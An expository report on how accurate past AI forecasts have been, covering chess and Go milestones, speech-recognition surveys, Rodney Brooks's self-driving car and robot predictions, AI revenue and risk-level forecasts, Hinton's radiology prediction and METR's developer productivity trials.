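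The best-known forecast from the trend is in the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, published in 1995. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. The paper presents this as an exception to the generally poor record of AI forecasting.

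If that account is right, the forecast was very accurate, but it was easier than the earlier ones because it looked only two years ahead. Marsland and Wilkins (1991), in *IJCAI 1991 Panel*, had already described computers as having reached grandmaster level and beginning to compete for the world championship. A 1975 forecast of 1997, made from the same kind of chart, would be much stronger evidence for the method.

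The trend could justify a forecast of "the late 1990s" but not a particular year, so getting the exact year right also took some luck. When two ratings are equal, each side has an even chance in a match, so the first victory could easily come a year or two before or after the lines cross. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) gives the 1997 score as 3.5–2.5, which is the expected result for a lead of about 60 points by the formula above. If Kasparov had drawn one of the games he lost, the match would have been tied.

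### Go

A chess player usually has about 40 legal moves, while a Go player can have up to 361. This makes it impractical to examine every move in Go, and Go programs stayed weak long after 1997.

Go programs were improving by 2014, when several people estimated how long they would take to beat the best humans. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, though he disliked making predictions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had been gaining about one dan, a grade of playing strength, each year, and that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016, about two years after these forecasts. The ratio of actual to predicted time was about 0.2.

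Chess and Go both had a trend that someone extended into a forecast. Chess programmers kept to roughly the same method and ran it on faster machines until their programs passed the champion. In Go, DeepMind added neural networks that learned to suggest moves and judge positions, and strength rose far faster than one dan a year. Bostrom's calculation was reasonable as long as nobody found a much better method.

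AlphaGo's method would have been hard to predict in 2014, but forecasters could have allowed for the chance of something like it. The trend that Bostrom extended had begun with a new method in 2006, when Coulom and others started to choose moves by simulating many random continuations. That method transformed the field, so another such change within the next decade was plausible. A forecaster might therefore have kept 2024 as the central estimate but given much more probability to the few years after 2014.

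An earlier forecast for Go was much closer on timing than the ones from 2014. Hsu wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that a Go machine of world-champion level could be built within ten years, and AlphaGo arrived in nine. But he wrongly expected it to use brute-force search, as Deep Blue had, which is a reason not to infer much from a single correct date.

The direction of the errors in games also changed over time. Simon, Newell and McCarthy predicted victory too early, and the Go forecasters of 2014 predicted it too late. The 2016 survey began two months after AlphaGo's victory, and its forecasts for StarCraft and Angry Birds were again too early. The researchers may have overcorrected after Go, but it is hard to tell because nobody asked them about these games before the match.

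### Five rounds of speech forecasts

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, began his survey at a 1997 workshop on speech recognition. He gave attendees twelve statements and asked them to write down the year each would become true, or "X" for never. He repeated the survey about every six years, later with Ricard Marxer, and added more statements. The table gives median answers from *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023).

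| Statement (shortened) | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Booking flights by phone with a machine is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
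| A machine can pass as human for over ten minutes on the phone | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| No more need for speech research | Never | Never | Never | Never | 2100 |
| Translating telephones connect people without a shared language | – | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-grams | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
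| **Median for the original twelve statements** | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| **"Never" answers to the original twelve** | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
| **Respondents** | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |

Between 1997 and 2009, the overall median forecast date moved 18 years later, so it went from 13 years away to 19. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future seemed generally no nearer than before. By 2021 the median had moved only two more years and was nine years away. But only 21 people answered the survey that year, and they may have been unusually enthusiastic.

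Many respondents seem to have favoured predictions about ten years ahead. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) found that answers peaked around that distance in both of the first two rounds. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar clustering in predictions of human-level AI, but at about twenty years ahead.

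The workshop agreed not to publish the 1997 results because attendees feared that such negative answers would put off funding agencies. Yet most of those answers were too optimistic. In 1997, nine of the original statements had a median date of 2020 or earlier. By 2021, respondents had moved all nine dates later, by an average of nearly 16 years, and judging by the new median dates, only two of the nine statements had come true.

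Forecasts for the other three statements moved earlier. Respondents in 2021 brought the ten-minute phone call forward from 2050 to 2030. They also gave dates to two statements that most of their predecessors had said would never come true: the end of speech research, and people missing work because they were hoarse from talking to machines. So the researchers moved their near forecasts later and their distant ones earlier, which an average over all twelve statements would hide, as the total did in the 2016 survey.

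### Checking the speech forecasts

These forecasts are harder to score than forecasts about chess, because specialists disagree about whether and when they came true. In 2015 the answers on PC dictation ranged from 2002 to 2050, according to Moore and Marxer (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, an earlier paper with the same main title. If dictation arrived in 2007, when Windows began to include it, the 1997 forecast has a ratio of 3.3. If it arrived in 2020, the median answer of the 2021 respondents, the ratio is 7.7. On either date the forecast was far too early.

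Home voice recognition also arrived later than the first respondents expected. Amazon introduced its Echo speaker in late 2014, and Moore and Marxer treat the statement as having come true by 2021. If 2021 is the right date, the 1997 forecast has a ratio of 2.4 and the 2009 forecast has a ratio of 1.1, so forecasts had improved by the third round.

The 1997 forecast that automatic flight booking by phone would become the norm was wrong for a different reason. Customers had started booking on websites, so better speech recognition could not have made the forecast correct. In 2015, 41% of respondents said that automatic booking by phone would never be the norm, and some explained that websites were easier to use. It is still not the norm in 2026, so the forecast has a ratio of at least 2.9.

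The statement about human transcribers is the closest of the twelve to a pure test of accuracy, and the oldest forecast for it was the best. The 1997 respondents said 2020. Moore's *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* records that Microsoft's Xuedong Huang claimed parity with humans in August 2017, on a standard test of recorded telephone conversations, which are easier to transcribe than speech in a noisy room. Levermore judged that AI could transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical human by February 2023. The 1997 forecast has a ratio of 0.9 using the first date and 1.1 using the second. The 2009 respondents said 2035, for ratios of only 0.3 and 0.5. Slow progress had presumably discouraged them shortly before it sped up.

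The accuracy of forecasts about translating telephones depends heavily on what counts as one. Ray Kurzweil, who supplied this prediction, had expected them in the 2000s, and the 2003 respondents said 2030. Microsoft launched Skype Translator in December 2014, and Samsung began selling phones that translate ordinary calls in January 2024. Measured against either date, Kurzweil was too early and the researchers were too late. In 2021, seven years after Skype Translator launched, respondents still put the event thirteen years away, in 2034, so they must have had something better or more widely used in mind.

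Moore and Marxer report that the 2009 survey found no correlation between respondents' optimism and their years in the field. A forecaster's employer may have mattered more. In 2015 Huang predicted that machines would translate speech as well as a human by 2020, while the median respondent in that year's survey said 2050.

Two of the statements added in 2003 were about methods instead of products. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, and a hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of unseen states that produce the sounds. Both were standard tools at the time. In 2003, 47% of respondents said that most recognisers would never abandon n-grams, and 41% said the same of hidden Markov models, but by 2021 nobody said this of either method. Modern recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, can work without either. If most recognisers had stopped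 using both methods by 2026, the ratios for the 2003 forecasts are at most 0.24 for n-grams and 0.62 for hidden Markov models. The people who built speech recognisers expected their products to spread sooner than they did. They also overestimated how long their methods would last, as the Go forecasters did in 2014.

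## How accurate were forecasts about robots and self-driving cars?

Car companies expected driverless cars too early, just as speech researchers had expected dictation too early, and the car companies had far more money at stake. The most useful record of forecasts checked against results comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to check them every year until 2050.

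Brooks (2018) dated predictions in three ways. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by 2028, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050, when he would be 95. He sometimes gave both a NET and a BY date. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. His milestones for driverless cars are about "viable sustainable businesses", so a demonstration does not count. The 2016 survey instead asked when tasks would be feasible.

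### Brooks's verdicts on his own forecasts

In mid-2026, Brooks reviewed his full tables for the last time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). By then he had judged 10 of the 19 dates in his table on cars and 13 of the 20 in his table on robotics and AI. The grouping below is based on his comments.

| Subject | Dates decided | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis, deliveries, lanes and parking | 9 | 8 held, 1 disputed |
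| Electric car sales | 1 | Held |
| Physical robots | 4 | All held |
| New AI methods and conversational agents | 4 | 3 held, 1 too optimistic |
| Opinions of researchers, journalists and investors | 5 | Hard to check |

Brooks's forecasts about driverless cars and robots included 13 dates that can now be judged, and 12 of them held. All 13 were "no earlier than" (NET) dates, which can fail only if something happens too soon. For example, Brooks said that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. There is still no such lane, so the forecast held, although he admits that he was too optimistic. Someone who knew nothing about robots and wrote "NET 2028" beside all 13 would have been right on at least ten. The record is good evidence that progress was slow, but much weaker evidence that Brooks can tell which advances will come first.

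Brooks also made five of the rulings before the forecast's date had arrived. One was on his forecast that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had served five cities in 2025. Brooks expected it to reach ten in 2026 and did not expect it to grow fivefold in 2027. But Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it was open to the public in 14 by September 2026. If Waymo keeps adding nine cities every eight months, it will have 32 at the end of 2027 and Brooks will be right. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will pass 50. His forecast will probably hold, but he ruled on it too soon.

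Brooks grades his own forecasts, which matters most for the disputed one. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Brooks (2025) concedes that Waymo has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He introduced a new verdict, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking the forecast wrong. It covers achievements that look like the real thing but depend on people behind the scenes. Waymo's remote staff do not steer the cars, but they can tell one to go round a parked truck or ignore a dead traffic light. Brooks adds that the cars sometimes drop him half a block from home.

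The objection about remote staff looks weaker now. Brooks put their interventions at one every mile or two. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures of 161,824 stops for remote help over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The two figures may not count the same thing, since a car can presumably ask for advice without stopping. Brooks has also been inconsistent, because he accepted Waymo-style services as driverless when he ruled on the 50-city forecast. By that definition, the service arrived in about half the time he had allowed, and his 2032 forecast failed unless the imperfect drop-offs disqualify the service.

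### What companies promised

Brooks has kept a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made about self-driving cars by 2017. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* reports that the target dates for 18 had passed and that none of those had come true, even late. He uses the chart to illustrate hype, so it may not be a fair sample of what the industry expected. The 18 failures are also far from independent, because every company was relying on much the same technology.

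The table gives some of these forecasts and several later ones.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, by 2017 | Driverless technology on the market in 2021 | Shut down Argo, its joint venture with Volkswagen, in 2022 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, by 2017 | Fully autonomous cars by 2024 | Not met |
| Waymo, before 2018 | Paid rides near Phoenix with no safety driver in 2018 | Rides with no driver began in one suburb in 2019 |
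| Tesla, early 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road by 2020 | None by January 2023 |
| Chris Urmson, June 2019 | A few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years | Almost certainly met |
| Tesla, 2024 | Unsupervised self-driving in Texas and California in 2025 | Paying passengers in Austin still had a safety monitor in December 2025 |
| Tesla, October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Cut to about 60 in November |
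| Waymo, for 2025 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | Met |
| Waymo, for 2026 | Service in five more US cities, making ten | 14 cities by September |

The early forecasts missed by a wide margin. Tesla forecast a million robotaxis in less than two years. More than seven years have passed without them, so the wait is already at least 4 times as long as forecast and still growing. For Ford, the wait has been at least twice as long as forecast. Waymo's plan for 2018, described in MishTalk's *Waymo to Offer Paid-Ride Robot-Only Chauffeurs 2018*, missed by much less.

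Executives may announce a date to set a target for engineers or to attract investors, so their promises are not always their best guesses. Brooks counted 2024 as the eleventh year in a row that Tesla's chief executive had promised unsupervised driving for the following year. Such promises are still worth scoring because many people relied on them, but they show little about what the engineers privately believed.

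One expert from that period, Urmson, did much better. He helped develop Google's self-driving cars before founding Aurora, which makes driving software. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes him as expecting small-scale deployment within five years and driverless cars "everywhere" in 30 to 50. Waymo gave 4 million rides in 2024 and had 1,500 cars by May 2025, so it very likely had several hundred by his deadline in mid-2024. The second half of the forecast can't be scored before 2049. Urmson had as much reason as anyone to promote the technology, but he distinguished between deploying the first few hundred cars and widespread use.

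In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers also gave a 50% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do a truck driver's work better and more cheaply than people. That date has not arrived, and self-driving taxis limited to approved parts of certain cities are not enough evidence to judge the forecast.

Waymo's recent forecasts were accurate, probably because the company was extending a service that already worked and looked only about a year ahead. This fits a rule Brooks set out in 2018. He expects a technology to arrive fairly soon if versions of it are already in use at scale and need only gradual improvement, much later if only prototypes exist, and later still if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory.

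### Where driverless taxis stand

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, or about 51,000 a day. According to Hubbard, that was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak of April. Ridership was weak in the summer, partly because Waymo had halted freeway driving for more than two months. In the third quarter, its cars drove nearly 48% of their miles without a passenger. Reported collisions fell from 291 to 201, or six per million miles. The regulator counts any contact as a collision, however slight.

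Other US companies are far behind. Amazon's Zoox runs small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following them. General Motors closed its taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending $10 billion. The executives of 2017 were right that cars would carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but wrong about when and about how many companies would manage it.

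### Robots in the home

Brooks said that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He said a robot that could carry a package from a van to inside the front door would not be demonstrated before 2025 or deployed before 2028. He also expected that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028.

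Brooks reports that none of these robots exists. Some laboratories have shown robots doing one care task, but he has seen none that does it reliably. A 2019 film by a carmaker and a robotics company showed a humanoid robot carrying a parcel from a van up three steps to a doorstep, in tidy surroundings, but Brooks's condition requires the robot to put the parcel inside. He had hoped for more progress and says he was too optimistic about robots, as the 2016 survey had been about laundry.

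These verdicts are less secure than those on taxis, because they rest mainly on what Brooks has seen and is willing to count. He excludes small four-legged robots from the home test because he considers them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful once they arrive. But in 2018 he specified only a robot that could navigate the home, and he accepts that four-legged robots climb better than humanoids. Someone who applied his 2018 wording literally might decide that a four-legged robot had already passed. Brooks also runs a company that sells warehouse robots steered by a handlebar, so he has a commercial reason to doubt the machines that others promote.

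But many leaders of humanoid companies also considered their field overhyped, according to a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that Brooks quotes. The technology chief of Agility Robotics said his firm was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Another humanoid company's chief executive has forecast that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes in roughly four years. iRobot has sold a far simpler product since 2002 and has put 55 million robots in homes. The forecast isn't due yet, but according to Brooks humanoids run for minutes on a battery, can't get up after a fall, and need a remote operator for nearly all the handling they do in front of visitors.

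### Why were forecasts of physical tasks too early?

The usual explanation for the delay in driverless cars is that rare events are hard to prepare for. In 1987 a team in Munich had a van drive itself 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour. But a system that can handle an ordinary hour of driving may still fail at something that happens once in a million miles, and a car has to drive three million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering such an event. There are also many kinds of rare event.

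Cruise's history supports this explanation. In 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull off the road. The company suspended its service and never recovered. Waymo faced a rare event in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars waited too long and blocked junctions. Waymo still kept expanding. A company can evidently handle many rare events by employing people to help, though this raises the cost. Rare events do not explain the absence of home robots, because robots still struggle with ordinary stairs and door handles.

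A shortage of data may also explain the missed forecasts. Language models could learn from text already online, while a robot's experience has to come from machines or human demonstrators. In 2024 an industry association put all autonomous driving to date at 70 million miles, which Americans together drive in about twelve minutes. Data has since become much less scarce for Waymo, which drove almost half that distance in California in a single quarter of 2026. Tesla can collect recordings from far more cars, because it can use its customers', yet it has missed its target dates year after year, so the quantity of data can't be the whole problem. Brooks thinks companies working on robot hands are collecting the wrong kind of data, because they largely ignore forces and touch.

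Hardware limits explain slow progress in robots better than in self-driving cars. A driving program controls the steering, engine and brakes of a vehicle that manufacturers already know how to build, and Waymo used ordinary Jaguars with added sensors. A humanoid has around 80 joints and has to keep its balance. Brooks says the danger to people nearby rises roughly with the cube of the robot's weight. Makers have responded with lighter robots, but these are too weak to support an elderly person. Brooks has also seen little improvement over 40 years in the jointed robot hands in use, while suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from a jumbled pile. If software were the only obstacle, both hands and suction grippers should have improved.

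Regulators have delayed some services. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets after they caused traffic jams, obstructed emergency crews and injured people. Tesla could not get permits for several cities it had promised to enter in 2025. But Waymo satisfied the same Californian rules under which Cruise failed, and in August 2026 the state let it expand across 18 counties. Regulators therefore seem to have responded to safety problems more often than they caused the delays. Ford gave up on Argo for a different reason, because it decided that a staff of 2,000 was not the best way to serve its customers.

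Some of the delay may have nothing to do with physical machines. Brooks cites IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet defined in 1996. It faced no technical barrier, and by his own rules of thumb, everyone should have been using it by about 2010. At the end of 2017, its share of traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. Forecasts of business use are too early for software as well, so the gap between forecasts about cars and forecasts about test scores partly reflects the difference between adoption and capability.

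### Have the sceptics become too pessimistic?

Waymo's growth has already made some of the doubters look too pessimistic. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times said the removal of robotaxis had vindicated them, and quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter" might be just around the corner. A year later Brooks wrote that unless Waymo won enough business within two years to put profit in sight, large-scale use of remotely assisted taxis would not happen for a decade or two. Waymo has since expanded from 3 cities to 14, and it gave more rides in California in the third quarter of 2026 than it gave everywhere in 2024. It is much less clear whether Waymo is close to making a profit, because its cars drive so many miles without passengers.

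The case for faster progress in robots depends on a new method arriving. That could prove wrong anyone who extrapolates from 40 years of slow progress in robot hands, just as a new method proved the Go forecasters of 2014 wrong. Brooks doesn't expect learning methods to produce human-like dexterity in the next ten years. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, which will be hard to score. His 2018 forecasts are easier to test. He said that neither dexterous robot hands nor even an expensive robot that can find its way around an ordinary home would be generally available before 2030.

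## Are forecasts of AI's use, revenue and risks less accurate than forecasts of test scores?

There is fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on tests, and they have overestimated how soon it would have some effects outside them. Many people who follow AI believe this pattern holds for its effects in general, but forecasters have badly underestimated AI's revenue. Slow adoption explains part of the delay in driverless cars, which is a reason to expect forecasts of AI's effects to be less accurate than forecasts of its abilities.

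### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, with deadlines ranging from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, when Prieto finished analysing the tournament, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers posted in various branches of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

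He tested for bias by checking whether the results were spread evenly across the percentiles of the combined forecasts, as they should be for an unbiased group. Over all 69 questions, he could not distinguish them from an even spread. Within categories, benchmark results were higher than forecasters expected, while computing power and paper counts were lower. Economic indicators were also slightly lower, but chance could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the average percentile on benchmarks did not overlap with those for computing power or papers, and overlapped with the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points.

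The overestimates were often large. More than half of the results below the forecast median were also below the 10th percentile. With good calibration, only a fifth would have been.

Prieto considers whether AI advanced quickly on tests while its influence elsewhere lagged, but he doubts that his indicators can show this. One computing measure was the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Some of the fastest don't contain the graphics chips that AI developers use. The count of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The biggest forecasting errors on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which he attributes to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or very soon after.

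A more basic problem with using the tournament to compare abilities with effects is that two of the three categories in which forecasters expected too much don't measure effects. Computing power is an input to AI, and a paper count measures research activity. The third category, economic indicators, comes close to measuring AI's effect on the world, but the indicators also depend on interest rates and everything else that moves share prices, and the bias there was not statistically significant. Prieto was about 80% confident that forecasters really had underestimated benchmark progress, and thought the evidence of bias in the other categories was much weaker.

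### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is a better comparison, because the same people forecast test scores and effects over the same year. Their median forecasts for the tests were mostly good. The table shows how they did on the other questions, according to Epoch AI. For the risk levels, the forecast is the median probability that OpenAI would raise the level by one step under its 2023 safety framework.

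| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% | Raised |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% | Raised |
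| Model autonomy risk | Low | 65% | Raised |
| Persuasion risk | Medium | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the respondents were unusually bullish about AI. Misreading the question seems unlikely to explain the error. The question asked about annualised revenue, which is a single month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, that is much more than it earned over the year, so anyone who forecast the full year's revenue would have given a lower number. But of the 33 people who explained their answers, only two were clearly thinking of the full year, while nine mentioned annualised revenue.

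A better explanation is that the starting figure was out of date, but this accounts for at most about 40% of the miss. The figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI's analyst puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by about 3.4, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth. Revenue multiplied by about 4.8 over the following year, while many respondents had assumed that past growth of two or three times would continue.

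Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same error. She forecast about $17 billion and was too high on nearly all the benchmarks, the reverse of what she felt were her mistakes in earlier years. She first blamed a misreading, because $17 billion was very close to what the companies earned over all of 2025. She then realised she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading made no difference. Her forecast for December 2026 has a wide range for one made a year ahead, with a median of $110 billion, a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

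Whether revenue was harder to forecast than test scores depends on how one measures the error. The median revenue forecast's error was 44% smaller than that of a forecast of no change, which would have missed by $25.7 billion. By this measure, respondents did better on revenue than on SWE-bench Verified but worse than on Cybench. Their stated uncertainty was less accurate for revenue than for the five tests, since only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the result, compared with 70% to 87% for the tests.

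The forecasts of public concern were the clearest failure. The median forecast of 2% was wrong by about 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been wrong by about 0.2. A few respondents forecast more than 5%, some because they expected job losses to alarm people. Epoch AI's analyst suspects that many others picked a small round number. Respondents' ranges were less misleading than their medians, and 73% of the ranges contained the result.

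Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels have a mixed record. The three probabilities that can be scored add up to about 1.5 expected increases, and OpenAI raised all three levels. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three related questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. The largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where many respondents did not expect models to give meaningful help to people without specialist training.

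The answers to these questions also depended on both what the models could do and what OpenAI would say about them. Some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher level. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question about persuasion had no answer, however persuasive its models had become.

### A record with more topics

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has ended each edition since 2018 with predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, its authors grade each prediction as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits and 13 were partial hits, which gives a score of 57% when partial hits get half credit.

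In July 2026 the authors broke down the 59 predictions they had graded and concluded that they were better at predicting technology and the companies building it than deals and governments. The last column below adds the ten predictions they have graded since, using the topic labels in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

| Topic | Predictions graded by July 2026 | Score | Score with later verdicts |
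|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% | 68% (11 predictions) |
| Policy | 6 | 67% | 64% (7) |
| Research | 16 | 63% | 64% (18) |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% | 44% (8) |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% | 43% (7) |
| Investment | 4 | 38% | 38% (4) |

In July, predictions about industry, which include adoption and products, seemed more accurate than predictions about research. One more miss on industry then removed most of that lead. There are four predictions on investment, so a single verdict can move their score by 25 percentage points.

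The category labels can also be misleading. The eight hardware predictions cover matters such as whether Nvidia would complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm (it did not, as predicted) and whether the market value of ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, would reach $500 billion within a year (it was about $165 billion). None is about chip speed. The prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, which was a miss, is counted under industry. Moving it to investment would raise the July score for industry to 83% and lower the score for investment to 30%.

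The predictions also vary greatly in difficulty. One correct industry prediction was that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. The leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. The forecasters also graded some of their predictions generously. In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing score with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They counted this as a hit even though Google's MaxViT had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.5%, against 90.9% for the leader.

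The forecasters say their misses were more about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It did not, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It is fair to hold them to a strict deadline, as they acknowledge. But they gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether they thought the event was likely that year or were making a bold guess.

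### Radiologists after ten years

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the most famous wrong forecast about AI's use. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Many retellings omit his qualification, quoted in The New Republic, that "It might be 10 years".

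The ten years have now passed, and Hinton's advice about training radiologists has proved badly wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since his statement. Employers can't find enough of them, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

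In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Gans separates Hinton's advice from the prediction behind it, that AI would take over the task of diagnosis. Gans thinks the prediction was within Hinton's expertise and the advice was not. Hinton therefore seems to be a good example of someone who understood a technology but misjudged its effect.

Hinton was wrong about the job, and his prediction about the task was not clearly right either. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a year after he spoke, a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most radiology models check for one condition in one kind of image, she explains in a passage Gans quotes, so a radiologist would need to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest share of a day's work. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York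 Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis and was wrong on timing but not direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

He has since given two reasons for the second mistake. The first, from an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), is that demand for health care is elastic, so when AI makes scans cheaper to interpret, hospitals perform more of them and still need radiologists. The second is that he knew too little about the job. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his admission that he had modeled the whole profession on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time.

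Rules also mattered, because Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Even if Hinton had correctly forecast how well every model would read scans, he could still have been wrong about the number of radiologists.

People who looked at radiologists' work made a better forecast than Hinton did. *Prediction Machines*, by Gans and his co-authors, discusses Hinton's statement and lists five roles in medical imaging that humans would keep in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overriding the machine. The book expresses less certainty that radiologists would fill those roles.

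### A trial with software developers

Radiology is a poor test of forecasting because so many things changed over the decade. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cleaner test run by METR. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether a programmer could use AI on each task, then compared how long the tasks took.

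| Forecasters | Forecast effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| The developers themselves | 24% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| **Measured effect** | **19% more** |

All three groups got the direction of the effect wrong. A forecast of no effect would have missed by 19 percentage points, while the developers missed by 43 and the experts by 57 or 58. The experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

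The developers could predict reasonably well how long each task would take. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged AI's effect on their speed, and even after using it they still believed it had reduced the time they needed by 20%.

The measured effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even the low end contradicts every group's forecast. The setting was also unusual, because the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

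The forecasts may have been wrong mainly about timing. METR (2026) reports a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

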